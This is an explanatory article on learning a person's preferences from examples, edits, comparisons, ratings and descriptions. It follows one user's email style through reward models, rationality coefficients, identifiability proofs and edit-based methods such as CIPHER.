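# Learning a person's preferences from a few examples or from explicit feedback: reliability and user burden

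## Two ways to learn what a person wants: from examples and from direct answers

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what a person wants from evidence the person supplies. Recommendation services, household robots and language models that write on somebody's behalf depend on it because hardly anyone can write down a complete rule for what they like. There are two main kinds of evidence: examples of what the person has already written, done or chosen, and answers to direct questions, which can be ratings, choices between alternatives or descriptions.

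Suppose Ruth, who runs a small design studio, wants a language model to write her emails the way she would. Her complaints about its current drafts would be ordinary. For *PersonaMail*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) watched eight regular email users write with existing AI tools. One always replaced the stock opening "I hope this message finds you well" with a personal greeting, and another kept cutting wordy explanations. The tools stored neither habit, so both people made the same edits in every new email.

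### What each route collects

Ruth could hand over three emails she has already sent, one chasing a late invoice, one declining a meeting and one thanking a client. Each is a demonstration, an example of the desired result that she produced herself. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, define a demonstration as independent of anything the system has done, and they generally assume it is optimal by the person's own standards. This is a strong assumption, because Ruth may have typed an email hurriedly on her phone between meetings.

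The assistant can also write a draft for Ruth to revise. Her revised version is an example of what she wants, and her changes imply that she prefers it to the draft.

The other kind of data is explicit feedback, the judgements Ruth gives when asked. She might compare two drafts and pick one (a pairwise comparison), or give a single draft 4 out of 5 (a rating). When she rates a draft, she has no second draft to compare it with. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that she therefore has to keep her ratings consistent herself, so that a 4 on Monday means the same as a 4 on Friday. Comparisons are generally easier to give, according to the survey, but each one provides little information.

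Finally, she might write a description: "short, friendly, no small talk". She is then judging features of emails in general, rather than a single email as she does with a rating. Several of the people whom Yao and colleagues observed found this hard, though it looks like the option that takes the least effort. One spoke of "spending 20 minutes thinking about these nuances" before writing anything. Others typed a single word such as "polite" and then found that the model applied it differently than they would.

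Learning from examples comes from control theory. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, trace it to work from 1964 on recovering an objective from optimal behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the idea into AI in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Reinforcement learning trains a program to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. Ng and Russell found that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Learning from comparisons rests on a statistical model from 1952, which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled up to large neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to teach tasks in which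 people can recognise good behaviour but can't necessarily demonstrate it, such as a simulated robot's backflip. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, and about an hour of this was enough to teach several new behaviours. Ruth can easily demonstrate an invoice reminder, but she may find it easier to recognise a good email ending a long collaboration than to write one.

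### Producing or judging, on request or in passing

Sorting everything into "examples" and "feedback" merges two separate distinctions. A person may produce something or judge something that already exists. And she may do either because a system asked her to, or in the course of her ordinary work. The 2023 survey keeps these apart as "involvement" and "explicitness", and Ruth's data fill every combination:

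| | On request | In the course of ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| **Produces** | Writes a sample email for the assistant to copy | Sends an email, which stays in her sent folder |
| **Revises** | Corrects a practice draft to show what was wrong | Fixes a draft because it has to go out today |
| **Judges** | Compares, rates or describes | Sends one of two suggested replies and ignores the other |

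Edits fall between examples and direct answers, because Ruth is writing with the assistant and may or may not be thinking about teaching it. Everyday choices are judgements that nobody asked for. A thumbs-up button fits neither category well, because Ruth presses it deliberately but only when she feels like it. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such volunteered ratings probably signal a strong opinion, and that silence can count as agreement if the person had the chance to object.

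Papers disagree about what counts as "explicit" feedback. In *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018), feedback is explicit if people give it knowingly through an interface and implicit if it is a by-product of their own task. The 2024 taxonomy also classifies written and spoken comments as implicit, because software must interpret them before use. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) counts natural-language prompts as explicit. Ruth's "no small talk" is therefore implicit in the 2024 taxonomy but explicit in the 2026 survey. The 2026 survey also notes that explicit signals are often highly informative but typically sparse, which is why developers so often rely on behaviour instead.

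An example from Ruth means different things depending on whether she is teaching or just working. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate this with a robot that has to learn whether people may walk on some grass. If they may, someone going about their business takes the grass and the pavement equally often, while someone teaching the robot always takes the grass. A walk along the pavement is therefore strong evidence that the grass is off limits if the walker is teaching, and weak evidence otherwise. Likewise, the absence of jokes in three of Ruth's emails probably means something if she picked them as lessons, but much less if they came straight from her sent folder.

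A system that doesn't know whether a person is teaching it or behaving ordinarily can mistake one for the other. Milli and Dragan prove that mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching never gives a better result than the reverse, whatever the task, as long as people's attempts to teach do at least some good. They then used data from 60 online participants who moved through small grid worlds, some playing for themselves and some demonstrating for a learner. Treating the behaviour as ordinary worked about as well as treating it as teaching, even for the participants who were trying to teach, apparently because people differ in how much they teach. Reading Ruth's emails as ordinary emails therefore looks like the safer default.

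### Every kind of data as a noisy choice

To get from Ruth's emails and answers to a reward function, most methods assume that she usually chooses what she prefers, but slips now and then, and slips more often when the options are close. The probability that she chooses option *c* is proportional to exp(β × reward of *c*). Written out in full:

P(*c*) = exp(β × r(*c*)) / Σ exp(β × r(*c′*))

Here r is the reward function, and the sum runs over every option *c′* she could have chosen. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably her choices follow her preferences. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows, her chance of making an error approaches zero.

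Suppose draft A is worth 2 to Ruth and draft B is worth 1. She picks A half the time with β = 0, about 73% of the time with β = 1, and about 95% of the time with β = 3. If the drafts differ by only 0.02, she picks the better one 51.5% of the time even at β = 3, which is close to a coin flip. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that asks its owner whether to merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. The question splits the range of speeds in half but is useless, because no passenger can feel the difference.

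The formula predicts choices from rewards, and Bayes' rule lets a system infer rewards from choices by shifting probability toward the candidate reward functions that made Ruth's actual choice likely. Suppose she cares about either brevity or warmth, with even odds at the start, and the draft with the quality she cares about is worth 1 to her and the other 0. She picks the short, brisk draft over the long, warm one. If the system assumes β = 2, the probability that she cares about brevity rises from 50% to 88%, but if it assumes β = 5, the same choice raises it to over 99%. Because the assumed β affects the result this much, Ghosal and colleagues advise guessing low when in doubt. Christiano and colleagues added another safeguard by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability of a preference can't exceed 95%, however large the gap between the options.

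In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed that this formula covers almost every kind of data, provided one can say which set of options the person was choosing from. For a comparison, the set is the two drafts on the screen. For a demonstration, it is everything Ruth could have produced, so her invoice reminder counts as a choice over all the other reminders she might have written. Demonstrations are attractive because Ruth has searched through options that no interface could list. But software can only approximate the sum over all possible emails, and nobody observes which emails were in the set. If Ruth wrote all three emails on her phone, long and elaborate messages were never really among her options, and a system that assumes they were will overestimate how much she likes brevity. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) sorts wrong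 guesses about the set into classes and finds that some of them neither help nor hurt on average.

An edit can be interpreted in more than one way. Jeon and colleagues treat it as a choice between two options, the original and the revision. If Ruth changes only an email's greeting, her edit shows that she prefers the new email to the old one, but not whether she likes the rest. Treating the finished email as a demonstration assumes more, because it takes every sentence she left alone as one she wanted, including any she merely tolerated. Both interpretations are in use. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) lists writing systems that infer preferences from edits alongside others that work from samples of a person's text.

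Ratings are harder to treat as a choice among options. For simple praise and punishment, Jeon and colleagues define the options as what the system did and what the person expected it to do, because experiments show that people reward and punish relative to their expectations. On that view, a 2 out of 5 from Ruth might mean that the draft was bad, or that it was decent on a day when she hoped for an excellent one. In their 2025 experiments, Metz and colleagues don't use the choice model for ratings and instead fit the predicted reward directly to the number.

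When Ruth describes what she wants, her options are the other things she could have said. A blank email would literally satisfy "no small talk", but a system that considers those options can rule it out, because Ruth would have asked for a blank email if she had wanted one.

Since the same formula gives each piece of data a probability, a program can multiply the probabilities and learn from three emails, an edit and a rating at once. Ghosal and colleagues argue that each type of data should have its own β, because picking between two drafts may be much easier than writing one. Earlier work mostly set β to 1 or another fixed value.

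All of this assumes that Ruth has a real preference behind her noisy answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that somebody who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference. But models of this type can't distinguish that person from someone who has no opinion and answers to be helpful, or from someone whose answers depend on the wording of the question or the order of the options.

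### Weighing effort against match

Sample efficiency is how well a method predicts or satisfies the person after a given number of examples or answers. Ambiguity limits it because several preferences may explain the same data equally well. Ruth's three emails all skip the pleasantries, but they all went to people she knows. She may dislike pleasantries or use them only with strangers, and thirty more emails to the same people wouldn't show which. Descriptions can be ambiguous too. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) mentions a reader who says he enjoys articles about tennis. He might mean the professional circuit, or he might want to improve his serve.

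Preference data, and whatever a system infers from them, are reliable if they come out the same on repetition and match what the person wants in new cases. Psychologists usually call only the first property "reliability" and call the second "validity". Scores can have the first without the second. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative", and whose scores will therefore be very stable but measure something other than what the researcher intended.

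User burden is the time and the mental and physical effort a method requires of the person. It depends on the effort per item and the number of items, so a method with easy questions can still be burdensome. The contractors Christiano and colleagues hired took only three to five seconds on an average comparison, but they made hundreds or thousands of comparisons per task, which took between 30 minutes and five hours.

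Li and colleagues put burden and match into a single objective. A good way of eliciting preferences minimises, on average over people,

*a* × cost of specifying the preference + *b* × disagreement between model and person

The cost could be the number of words the person types. The disagreement could be the average gap between the model's answers and the person's own on cases the model hasn't seen. The weights *a* and *b* set how much effort a better match is worth. (Li and colleagues write them as α and β, but their β has nothing to do with the rationality coefficient.)

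A method should be judged on both how well it matches Ruth's preferences and how much effort it requires from her. An assistant that never asks her anything requires the least effort but writes generic emails, while one that has her dictate every message matches her perfectly but saves her no work. Between these extremes, which of two methods ranks higher can depend on how much weight match and effort each get, and Ruth may weigh them differently from her business partner. Li and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by giving every method the same five minutes of the person's time and comparing only the match. That is a fair way to hold time constant, though five minutes of composing a paragraph may well be more tiring than five minutes of clicking.

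The balance also depends on how long the person keeps using the system, because she answers a question once and benefits from the answer repeatedly. In *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question that lowers utility by 0.15 units when asked but improves each relevant task by 0.05. It isn't worth asking for one task, but it is for four. They count the privacy a person gives up by answering as well as the effort. In their tests with simulated user profiles, an agent that asked about every unknown preference had lower net utility than one that asked nothing. But about a third of the preferences worth acquiring over 20 tasks were worth it only because they would be used repeatedly. A rule that considered only the current task acquired 5.1% of these, compared with 80.3% for a rule that counted future use. Ruth uses a greeting in nearly every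 email she sends, so a question about it would soon be worth her effort, while one about how she words condolences might never be.

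## What mathematical analysis shows about examples and comparisons

More data of the same kind can't always remove ambiguity, as Ruth's emails to people she knows illustrate. A reward function is *partially identifiable* when even unlimited data leave more than one candidate. The size of the set of remaining candidates depends on the kind of data, so mathematicians can compare examples with direct answers without knowing how many of each a person is willing to give.

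### What unlimited data leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out this set for the most common kinds of data. They consider tasks with a series of steps, where each step leads from one situation to another and earns some reward. Ruth's pursuit of a late invoice is one such task. She sends a reminder, the client promises to pay or stays silent, and she follows up until the money arrives or she gives up.

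If Ruth always acts perfectly by her own standards, watching her forever shows which action is best in each situation she gets into, but not how much better it is than the alternatives. For example, she would send a second reminder instead of phoning every time, whether the reminder was slightly better or vastly better.

Slips make her behaviour more informative. If she follows the noisy choice formula, she will phone almost as often as she writes when the two are nearly as good, and hardly ever when phoning is much worse. With unlimited observations, an observer could work out from these frequencies how much better writing is. Skalse and colleagues prove that two kinds of ambiguity would remain even then, besides the unknown rewards of steps that never come up.

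One is about when the reward arrives. Suppose one reward function gives Ruth 10 points when the money comes in and nothing before that. Another gives her 4 points when the client promises to pay and 6 more when the money comes in, but takes the 4 back if the client breaks the promise. Every possible course of events adds up to the same total under both (leaving aside any discount for delay), so Ruth would behave identically. Her behaviour can't show whether she values the promise for itself. In general, the following change to a reward function R leaves no trace in behaviour:

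R′(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Here *s* is the current situation, *a* is the action and *s′* is the situation that follows. Φ can assign any number of points to each situation, and γ is the discount for delay. Researchers call this change potential shaping.

The other kind of ambiguity comes from chance. If a reminder brings a promise half the time and silence the other half, a reward of 2 for the promise and 0 for silence has the same effect on Ruth's decision to send it as a reward of 1 for each, because only the average reward matters to that decision.

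Comparisons can settle both points. Someone could show Ruth two short fragments, one in which the client promises to pay and one in which the client stays silent, and ask which she prefers. If she values only the money, neither fragment contains any reward, so she has no reason to prefer either. If the promise is worth 4 points to her, she will usually pick the fragment that contains it. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited noisy comparisons between fragments of any length determine the reward of every step that can happen, provided β is known. If people can compare only complete sequences of events from the beginning, some of the ambiguity about timing remains.

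This result requires the person to make mistakes, because the frequency of errors shows how far apart the options are, while error-free comparisons show only their order. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. At β = 1, the formula predicts that Ruth picks draft A over draft B 71% of the time if A is better by 0.9 points and 75% of the time if it is better by 1.1. Telling these apart with reasonable confidence would take roughly a thousand answers to the same question, and Ruth would soon be repeating her first answer from memory. The result is therefore a poor guide to what a few comparisons will reveal.

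Ambiguity is harmless if every remaining candidate recommends the same action. Nearly all the kinds of data that Skalse and colleagues examined are good enough for an assistant that only has to act well in the setting where it learned. The exception is error-free comparisons when outcomes depend on chance. But candidates that recommended the same action in the old setting may recommend different ones in a new setting. Suppose Ruth takes on new clients, who respond to a reminder with a promise 90% of the time. The reminder is now worth 1.8 points on average under the first of the two "luck" reward functions and still 1 under the second, so one may recommend sending it when the other does not. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the consequences of an action change, the learned reward for it can be essentially anything. This applies to every kind of demonstration described above, provided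 that rewards may depend on what happens after the action.

They also prove that combining two sources with different gaps leaves less ambiguity than using either one alone. But within one setting, most sources have similar gaps, so collecting data from several settings may help more than collecting several kinds of data.

### When comparisons rule out more than examples

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (July 2026) give a proposition that directly ranks the two kinds of data. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as brevity and warmth, and that the person never makes a mistake. Each example or answer then rules out the weightings that contradict it.

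Suppose Ruth can write an email that is both brief and warm, one that is only brief, or one that is only warm, and she writes the first. Her choice implies that neither brevity nor warmth counts against an email for her, which leaves a quarter of the possible weightings of the two. It doesn't show which she cares about more. If she then compares the other two emails and prefers the brief one, an eighth of all possible weightings is left.

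In the general proof, a demonstration amounts to a statement that what the person did is at least as good as everything else she could have done from the same starting point. Someone who compares every pair of outcomes makes all of those statements too, and also ranks the outcomes she would never choose. The comparisons therefore rule out every weighting that the demonstrations rule out, and some others. Larian and colleagues prove the same for corrections to a robot's movement, which are the closest thing to edits in their analysis.

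The proposition rests on strong assumptions: the person can compare any two outcomes, including ones with different starting points, always answers correctly, and can be asked any number of questions. According to an appendix, at least one of the rankings must also not already follow from the demonstrations, since otherwise the two methods would tie. Under these conditions, comparisons could hardly do worse than demonstrations, because they include all the information the demonstrations contain.

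With a limited number of queries, the ranking reverses. Larian and colleagues drew random demonstrations and comparisons in a small grid world with two features, using between 1 and 20 of each, and measured what share of the possible feature weightings remained. They ran 100 repetitions for each number. Demonstrations left the least ambiguity at every number of queries. A single demonstration eliminated most of the weightings, because it contrasts the best action with the alternatives at every step. Comparisons came close only at 15 or more. Larian and colleagues describe a crossover in which comparisons overtake demonstrations, but none appears in their measurements up to 20 queries.

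Counting queries this way favours demonstrations somewhat, since one demonstration is a whole path and one comparison is a single choice. The comparisons were also chosen at random, and random comparisons often provide little information. In a second environment, where the agent had to avoid lava, two randomly chosen paths rarely differed in how much lava they touched, so the learner gained little from asking which was better. When an algorithm chose both the environments and the queries, every kind of feedback led to nearly perfect behaviour in environments the learner hadn't seen. But that algorithm already knew the true reward function, which an assistant working for Ruth wouldn't know.

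Larian and colleagues also prove that even unlimited feedback of every kind from one environment can leave ambiguity that only another environment can resolve. For example, a system that learns only from emails to acquaintances may not learn how a person wants to write to anyone else, whether it reads the person's emails or asks them to compare drafts.

All the results so far assume that people compare two fragments by adding up the reward inside each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) doubt this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They compare a car speeding towards a wall it hasn't yet hit with one that escapes a crash with a scrape. Adding up the reward so far favours the first car, because the scrape lowers the second car's total and the first car's crash hasn't happened yet. Most people would presumably prefer the second. Ruth may likewise prefer the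 fragment with the client's promise because it makes payment more likely, even if she cares only about the money. A system that assumes she is adding up rewards would wrongly conclude that she values promises for themselves.

Knox and colleagues prove that even if people do add up rewards, comparisons can leave the reward function undetermined in ways that affect behaviour. They give three cases.

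The simplest case involves chance and error-free answers. Suppose Ruth can send a potential client a safe email, worth 0 points, or a bold pitch that has an even chance of winning the client or annoying them. Annoying the client loses her 10 points. The bold pitch is the better choice if winning is worth 11 points, but the safe email is better if winning is worth 9. In both cases Ruth ranks winning above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above annoyance, so no number of error-free comparisons between outcomes shows which email to send. But if Ruth acts optimally and sends the bold pitch, that demonstration shows that winning is worth at least 10 points to her. The July 2026 ranking therefore doesn't carry over to risky choices when people compare single outcomes. Larian and colleagues ran their experiments only in environments where each action has a certain result. Comparisons can also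 show which email to send if people compare the gambles themselves, "an even chance of winning or annoying the client" against "a safe email", but that question is harder to answer.

Tasks that can end early cause a different problem, which noise doesn't solve. If a task deducts 1 point per step until the person reaches a goal, the best plan is to finish quickly. If we add 2 points to every step, each step gains 1 point and the best plan is never to finish. Yet comparisons between fragments of equal length come out exactly as before, because both fragments gain the same amount. This is consistent with the work of Skalse and colleagues, who let people compare fragments of different lengths, including a single step with nothing at all. What people's comparisons reveal therefore depends heavily on which questions an interface allows.

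In the last case, where fragments are only one step long, comparing them can't reveal how much the person discounts the future, because they include no later steps. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known uses of comparisons to train language models treat each response as a single step. If Ruth picks the better of two drafts, her choice doesn't reveal how she weighs a quick payment against the client's goodwill next year.

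Knox and colleagues propose assuming that people judge fragments by regret, meaning how far each decision fell short of the best one available. They prove that unlimited comparisons made this way, with or without noise, determine a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. A drawback is that people must be able to recognise a good decision. Knox and colleagues also collected preferences from online workers for a game about delivering packages on a grid. Regret predicted these preferences better than summed reward did, and it led to behaviour that better matched the intended goal.

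### Preferences and mistakes can look alike

Regret and summed reward are two theories of how people's preferences lead to their answers. Every method needs such a theory, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that any simple one will be wrong to some degree. Most methods assume that people discount delays at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, but psychologists have found that neither is generally true. A natural response is to learn the theory from data as well, so that the system infers both Ruth's preferences and her mistakes from the same emails.

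Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone isn't enough to work out a person's preferences. Suppose Ruth ends every email with "Cheers". She may like the word and be good at getting what she likes, dislike it and be consistently terrible at getting what she likes, or have no preference and type it out of habit. All three explanations predict exactly the same emails, so more emails can't show which is right. As Skalse and Abate summarise the theorems, even a learner that looks for the simplest combination of preferences and decision-making will always have degenerate solutions available, which fit the data but get the preferences wrong.

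The noisy choice formula has a small version of the problem. Its probabilities depend on β × r, so they stay the same if β and r both change sign. A person with β = 2 who likes brevity makes the same choices as one with β = −2 who dislikes it and reliably picks what she dislikes. Doubling every reward and halving β also leaves the probabilities unchanged. Comparisons have the same problem, because answering a question is behaviour too. When Ruth says she prefers draft A, a system has to assume that she is trying to pick the draft she likes.

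That is a reasonable assumption, and we can dismiss the possibility that Ruth hates all her own emails. Ordinary cases are still ambiguous. If her emails are abrupt, she may like abruptness or she may just be busy, and the assistant should copy the abruptness only if she likes it. The assistant needs information beyond the emails to tell which is true.

One possible way to estimate how often people err is calibration, in which a researcher gives people a known goal, counts how often they fail to pursue it well, and assumes that they make similar errors when they pursue their own goals.

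### How much one noisy response reveals

Ghosal and colleagues used this kind of calibration to study β. They simulated people moving through a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, where the reward depended on the colours they stepped on. Each simulated person first pursued four known reward functions, giving five responses for each, and the learner estimated β from these responses. It then had to infer an unknown reward function from five more responses, choosing among 1,000 candidates.

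The learner did about as well with an estimated β as with the true value. A learner that always assumed β = 1 did much worse when people were noisier than it assumed, but about as well as the others when people were more accurate.

This asymmetry arises because a high β makes a system give more weight to mistaken answers. In the earlier example with a brisk draft and a warm one, suppose Ruth cares about brevity but picks the warm draft by accident. A system that assumes β = 2 lowers the probability that she cares about brevity from 50% to 12%. One that assumes β = 5 lowers it to under 1%. If both systems stop asking once either preference reaches 95% probability, the first will ask again, while the second will stop after a single wrong answer.

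Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that, after a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward function remains among the best-fitting ones at any assumed β, and a low value only makes the system slower to settle on one. However, underestimating β led to less accurate estimates of the rewards themselves, even where the resulting behaviour was about as good.

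A wrong β can also make a system ask for the wrong kind of data. In one simulation, people were very accurate when comparing (β = 10) and almost random when demonstrating (β = 0.1). Assuming β = 1 for every type of feedback was particularly damaging in that simulation when the system used this value to decide what to ask.

People's errors aren't purely random, so Ghosal and colleagues also simulated systematic biases. Estimating β helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or gave too much weight to the most intense moments. With both biases at once, the learner lost 37% of the achievable improvement over random behaviour when it assumed β = 1, 11% when it estimated β, and 5% when it knew the biases exactly. Estimating β made no difference when people were too optimistic or pessimistic about outcomes. When this bias was extreme, all the candidate reward functions explained the behaviour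 about equally badly. A single number for a person's accuracy, such as β, can therefore account for some kinds of error, but it can't separate preferences from mistakes in general.

Ghosal and colleagues ran a small experiment with seven real people, aged 21 to 58. Each participant gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made demonstrating hard. The agent moved six steps per second, and if the participant didn't press a key in time, it kept moving in its last direction. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and saw how long each path had spent on each colour.

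Estimating β improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the learner could choose between the two kinds of data (p = 0.0001). These results support estimating β separately for each kind. They don't show that people are generally worse at demonstrating than at comparing, because the interface used in the experiment guaranteed that result. The participants also worked towards reward functions displayed on the screen, so the experiment measured how accurately they could express a given goal, whereas Ruth has no displayed goal to refer to.

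Ghosal and colleagues found that when a person is equally accurate at demonstrations and comparisons, demonstrations are more informative only if β is high. In that case, the learner benefits from seeing a choice among everything the person could have done. When β is low, a well-chosen comparison gives the learner more information. The usual approach of collecting demonstrations first and asking questions afterwards therefore isn't always the best one.

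They explain the result with a toy model in which many of the available options give little information about the person. Here is the same idea with invented numbers. Suppose Ruth's style has three traits: brief or long, warm or cool, and formal or casual. That makes eight possible profiles, all equally likely at the start. There are eight drafts, one for each profile, and each scores one point for every trait that matches hers. There are also 24 bland drafts that score 1.5 whatever her profile is.

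When Ruth writes freely, she chooses among all 32 drafts. In the comparison, she chooses between one of the eight distinctive drafts and its exact opposite, such as a brief, warm, formal draft and a long, cool, casual one. Her β is the same for both tasks.

Information is measurable in bits. One bit is what it takes to halve a set of equally likely possibilities, so identifying one profile out of eight takes three bits. A bland draft reveals nothing, because Ruth is equally likely to write it under every profile. A distinctive draft reveals something about each trait, and matches her on any one of them with probability *p* = exp(β) / (1 + exp(β)). On average, free writing therefore yields

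P(distinctive draft) × 3 × [1 − H(*p*)] bits,

where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no event with probability *p*. The chance of a distinctive draft is (1 + exp(β))³ / [(1 + exp(β))³ + 24 exp(1.5β)].

For the comparison, the two drafts differ by 3 points under two of the eight profiles and by 1 point under the other six. If *q* = exp(3β) / (1 + exp(3β)) is the chance that she picks the better draft when the gap is 3 points, the comparison yields

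1 − [¼ H(*q*) + ¾ H(*p*)] bits.

| β | Chance of a bland draft | Free writing | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.035 bits | 0.11 bits |
| 1.5 | 58% | 0.40 bits | 0.46 bits |
| 3 | 19% | 1.77 bits | 0.79 bits |

At β = 0.5, Ruth usually writes something bland, and the comparison is about three times as informative as her draft because it removes the bland option. At β = 3, she usually writes a distinctive draft, which gives information about all three traits at once. A comparison can never yield more than one bit because it has only two possible answers. The two methods are equally informative at a β of about 1.7.

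The crossing point depends entirely on the invented numbers. Without the 24 bland drafts, free writing would yield slightly more than the comparison even at β = 0.5 (0.13 bits against 0.11). A badly chosen comparison would also yield much less than the one in the table, and a choice between two bland drafts would yield nothing.

Using the same β for both tasks may also understate how much information comparisons provide. With β = 1.5 for writing and β = 3 for comparing, one comparison yields twice as much information as one freely written email. Even with β = 3 for both, an email yields only about 2.2 times as much information as a comparison, so writing provides more information per minute only if it takes less than about 2.2 times as long.

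### What comparisons add to examples

Ruth could do both by writing emails and saying which of them she likes better. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) shows what those judgements add.

Suppose we only want to learn Ruth's ideal email length, and the lengths of her emails follow a bell curve of known width centered on it. From examples alone, the best estimate is their average length. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of pairs of emails, so cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many pairs. Now suppose Ruth also picks the better email in each pair. Jourdan and colleagues assume she prefers the email she is more likely to write, which here is the one closer to her ideal length.

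If her judgements are noisy, they help only modestly. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, though once *n* is large it is somewhat smaller than without them. By the figures Jourdan and colleagues give for a bell curve, each noisy judgement adds about 17% to the information in the pair, so judging a hundred pairs helps about as much as collecting 17 more pairs. The gain is small because two emails by the same person are often about equally good, and then her choice is close to a coin flip. In simulations with limited data, the estimate that used noisy judgements was worse than the plain average.

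Error-free judgements are far more informative. Suppose Ruth's ideal is 100 words. She writes emails of 80 and 130 words and prefers the shorter one. The midpoint is 105, so her ideal is below 105. She then writes emails of 70 and 120 words and prefers the longer one, so her ideal is above 95, which leaves a range of ten words. Every further pair sets another limit, and only the tightest limit on each side matters. Jourdan and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate now shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, so cutting it to a tenth takes only about ten times as many pairs. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate.

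A single mistaken choice is enough to make this method fail. If Ruth had accidentally chosen the 70-word email, the system would have permanently ruled out lengths above 95 words, including her true ideal. This is the extreme case of overestimating β, because the system assumes she never makes mistakes.

The faster rate also depends on how Ruth's preferences relate to her writing. Jourdan and colleagues prove it for bell curves and a few similar distributions, but it fails when the better of two samples is the same under every candidate. If everybody prefers the email with fewer typos, the assistant learns nothing about Ruth in particular when she prefers it too. The analysis also assumes that she prefers what she usually writes, which is doubtful because she may admire a more careful email than she normally has time for. In that case the assistant could learn something from her comparisons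 that isn't in her examples, but the analysis doesn't cover this.

Style has more dimensions than length alone. In simulations with 20 dimensions, a method that relied only on the limits set by error-free judgements did badly with few pairs. A method that started from the average and adjusted it to respect the limits did best throughout, and Jourdan and colleagues prove that, for bell curves, this method is never worse than the average alone. With *n* pairs in *d* dimensions, the adjusted method's error is roughly proportional to the smaller of √(*d*/*n*) and *d*^(3/2)/*n*. Ignoring constants, the error starts to shrink at the faster rate, in proportion to 1/*n*, once *n* exceeds *d*². For 20 traits, that is about 400 pairs of emails, all judged correctly.

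## Tests with simulated users who edit or supply text

The analyses so far treat a preference as a set of numbers, such as an ideal length or a weight for warmth. A language model can instead infer preferences from text, describe them in words, such as "short, friendly, no small talk", and add that description to its own instructions the next time it writes. Ruth could read the description and correct it, but researchers can't easily check it because they have no complete list of her preferences. Most have therefore tested these methods on simulated users, which are language models that receive a known list of preferences and then edit or write as a person with those preferences might.

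### From edits to a description

Much of this work starts from CIPHER, a method that Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. It leaves the language model itself unchanged and alters only the instructions. If Ruth used it for her emails, each request would go through these steps:

1. The assistant searches its records for the most similar past requests and retrieves the descriptions of Ruth's preferences that it stored with them (one or five in the experiments).
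2. If it finds several descriptions, the language model condenses them into one short phrase.
3. The assistant writes a draft with that phrase in its instructions.
4. Ruth edits the draft. The cost of the round is the edit distance, which is the smallest number of tokens (words or parts of words) that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to get from the draft to her version.
5. If the edit distance is above a threshold, the language model compares the two versions and names a preference that would explain the changes. Otherwise the assistant keeps the phrase it used for the draft.
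6. The assistant stores the phrase with the request.

The threshold in step 5 prevents the model from wrongly inferring that a person who changed nothing has no preferences. Models tend to make this error when they have to explain the lack of changes, although the draft may simply have met the person's preferences.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER in a setup called PRELUDE, with GPT-4 as the simulated user. Across 200 rounds, the assistant wrote either summaries or emails, and the user's preferences depended on the kind of document. For example, emails to friends had to be short and informal with no closing, while reports to superiors needed a professional greeting and closing. The assistant was not told which kind of document it had. For each draft, GPT-4 first judged whether it suited the preferences and revised it only if it did not. Without this check, GPT-4 rewrote every draft, including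 good ones.

With no learning, the simulated user changed an average of 156 tokens per email. The best version of CIPHER reduced this by 73%, to 42, and an assistant that knew the true preferences reduced it to 9. For summaries, CIPHER reduced the average by only 31%, from 241 tokens to 165, while an assistant that knew the preferences reduced it to 33. CIPHER therefore achieved more than three quarters of the reduction possible with known preferences for emails, but little more than a third for summaries. Its most common failure with summaries was in step 5. For instance, it often missed that the user wanted short sentences, even when the edits made this clear.

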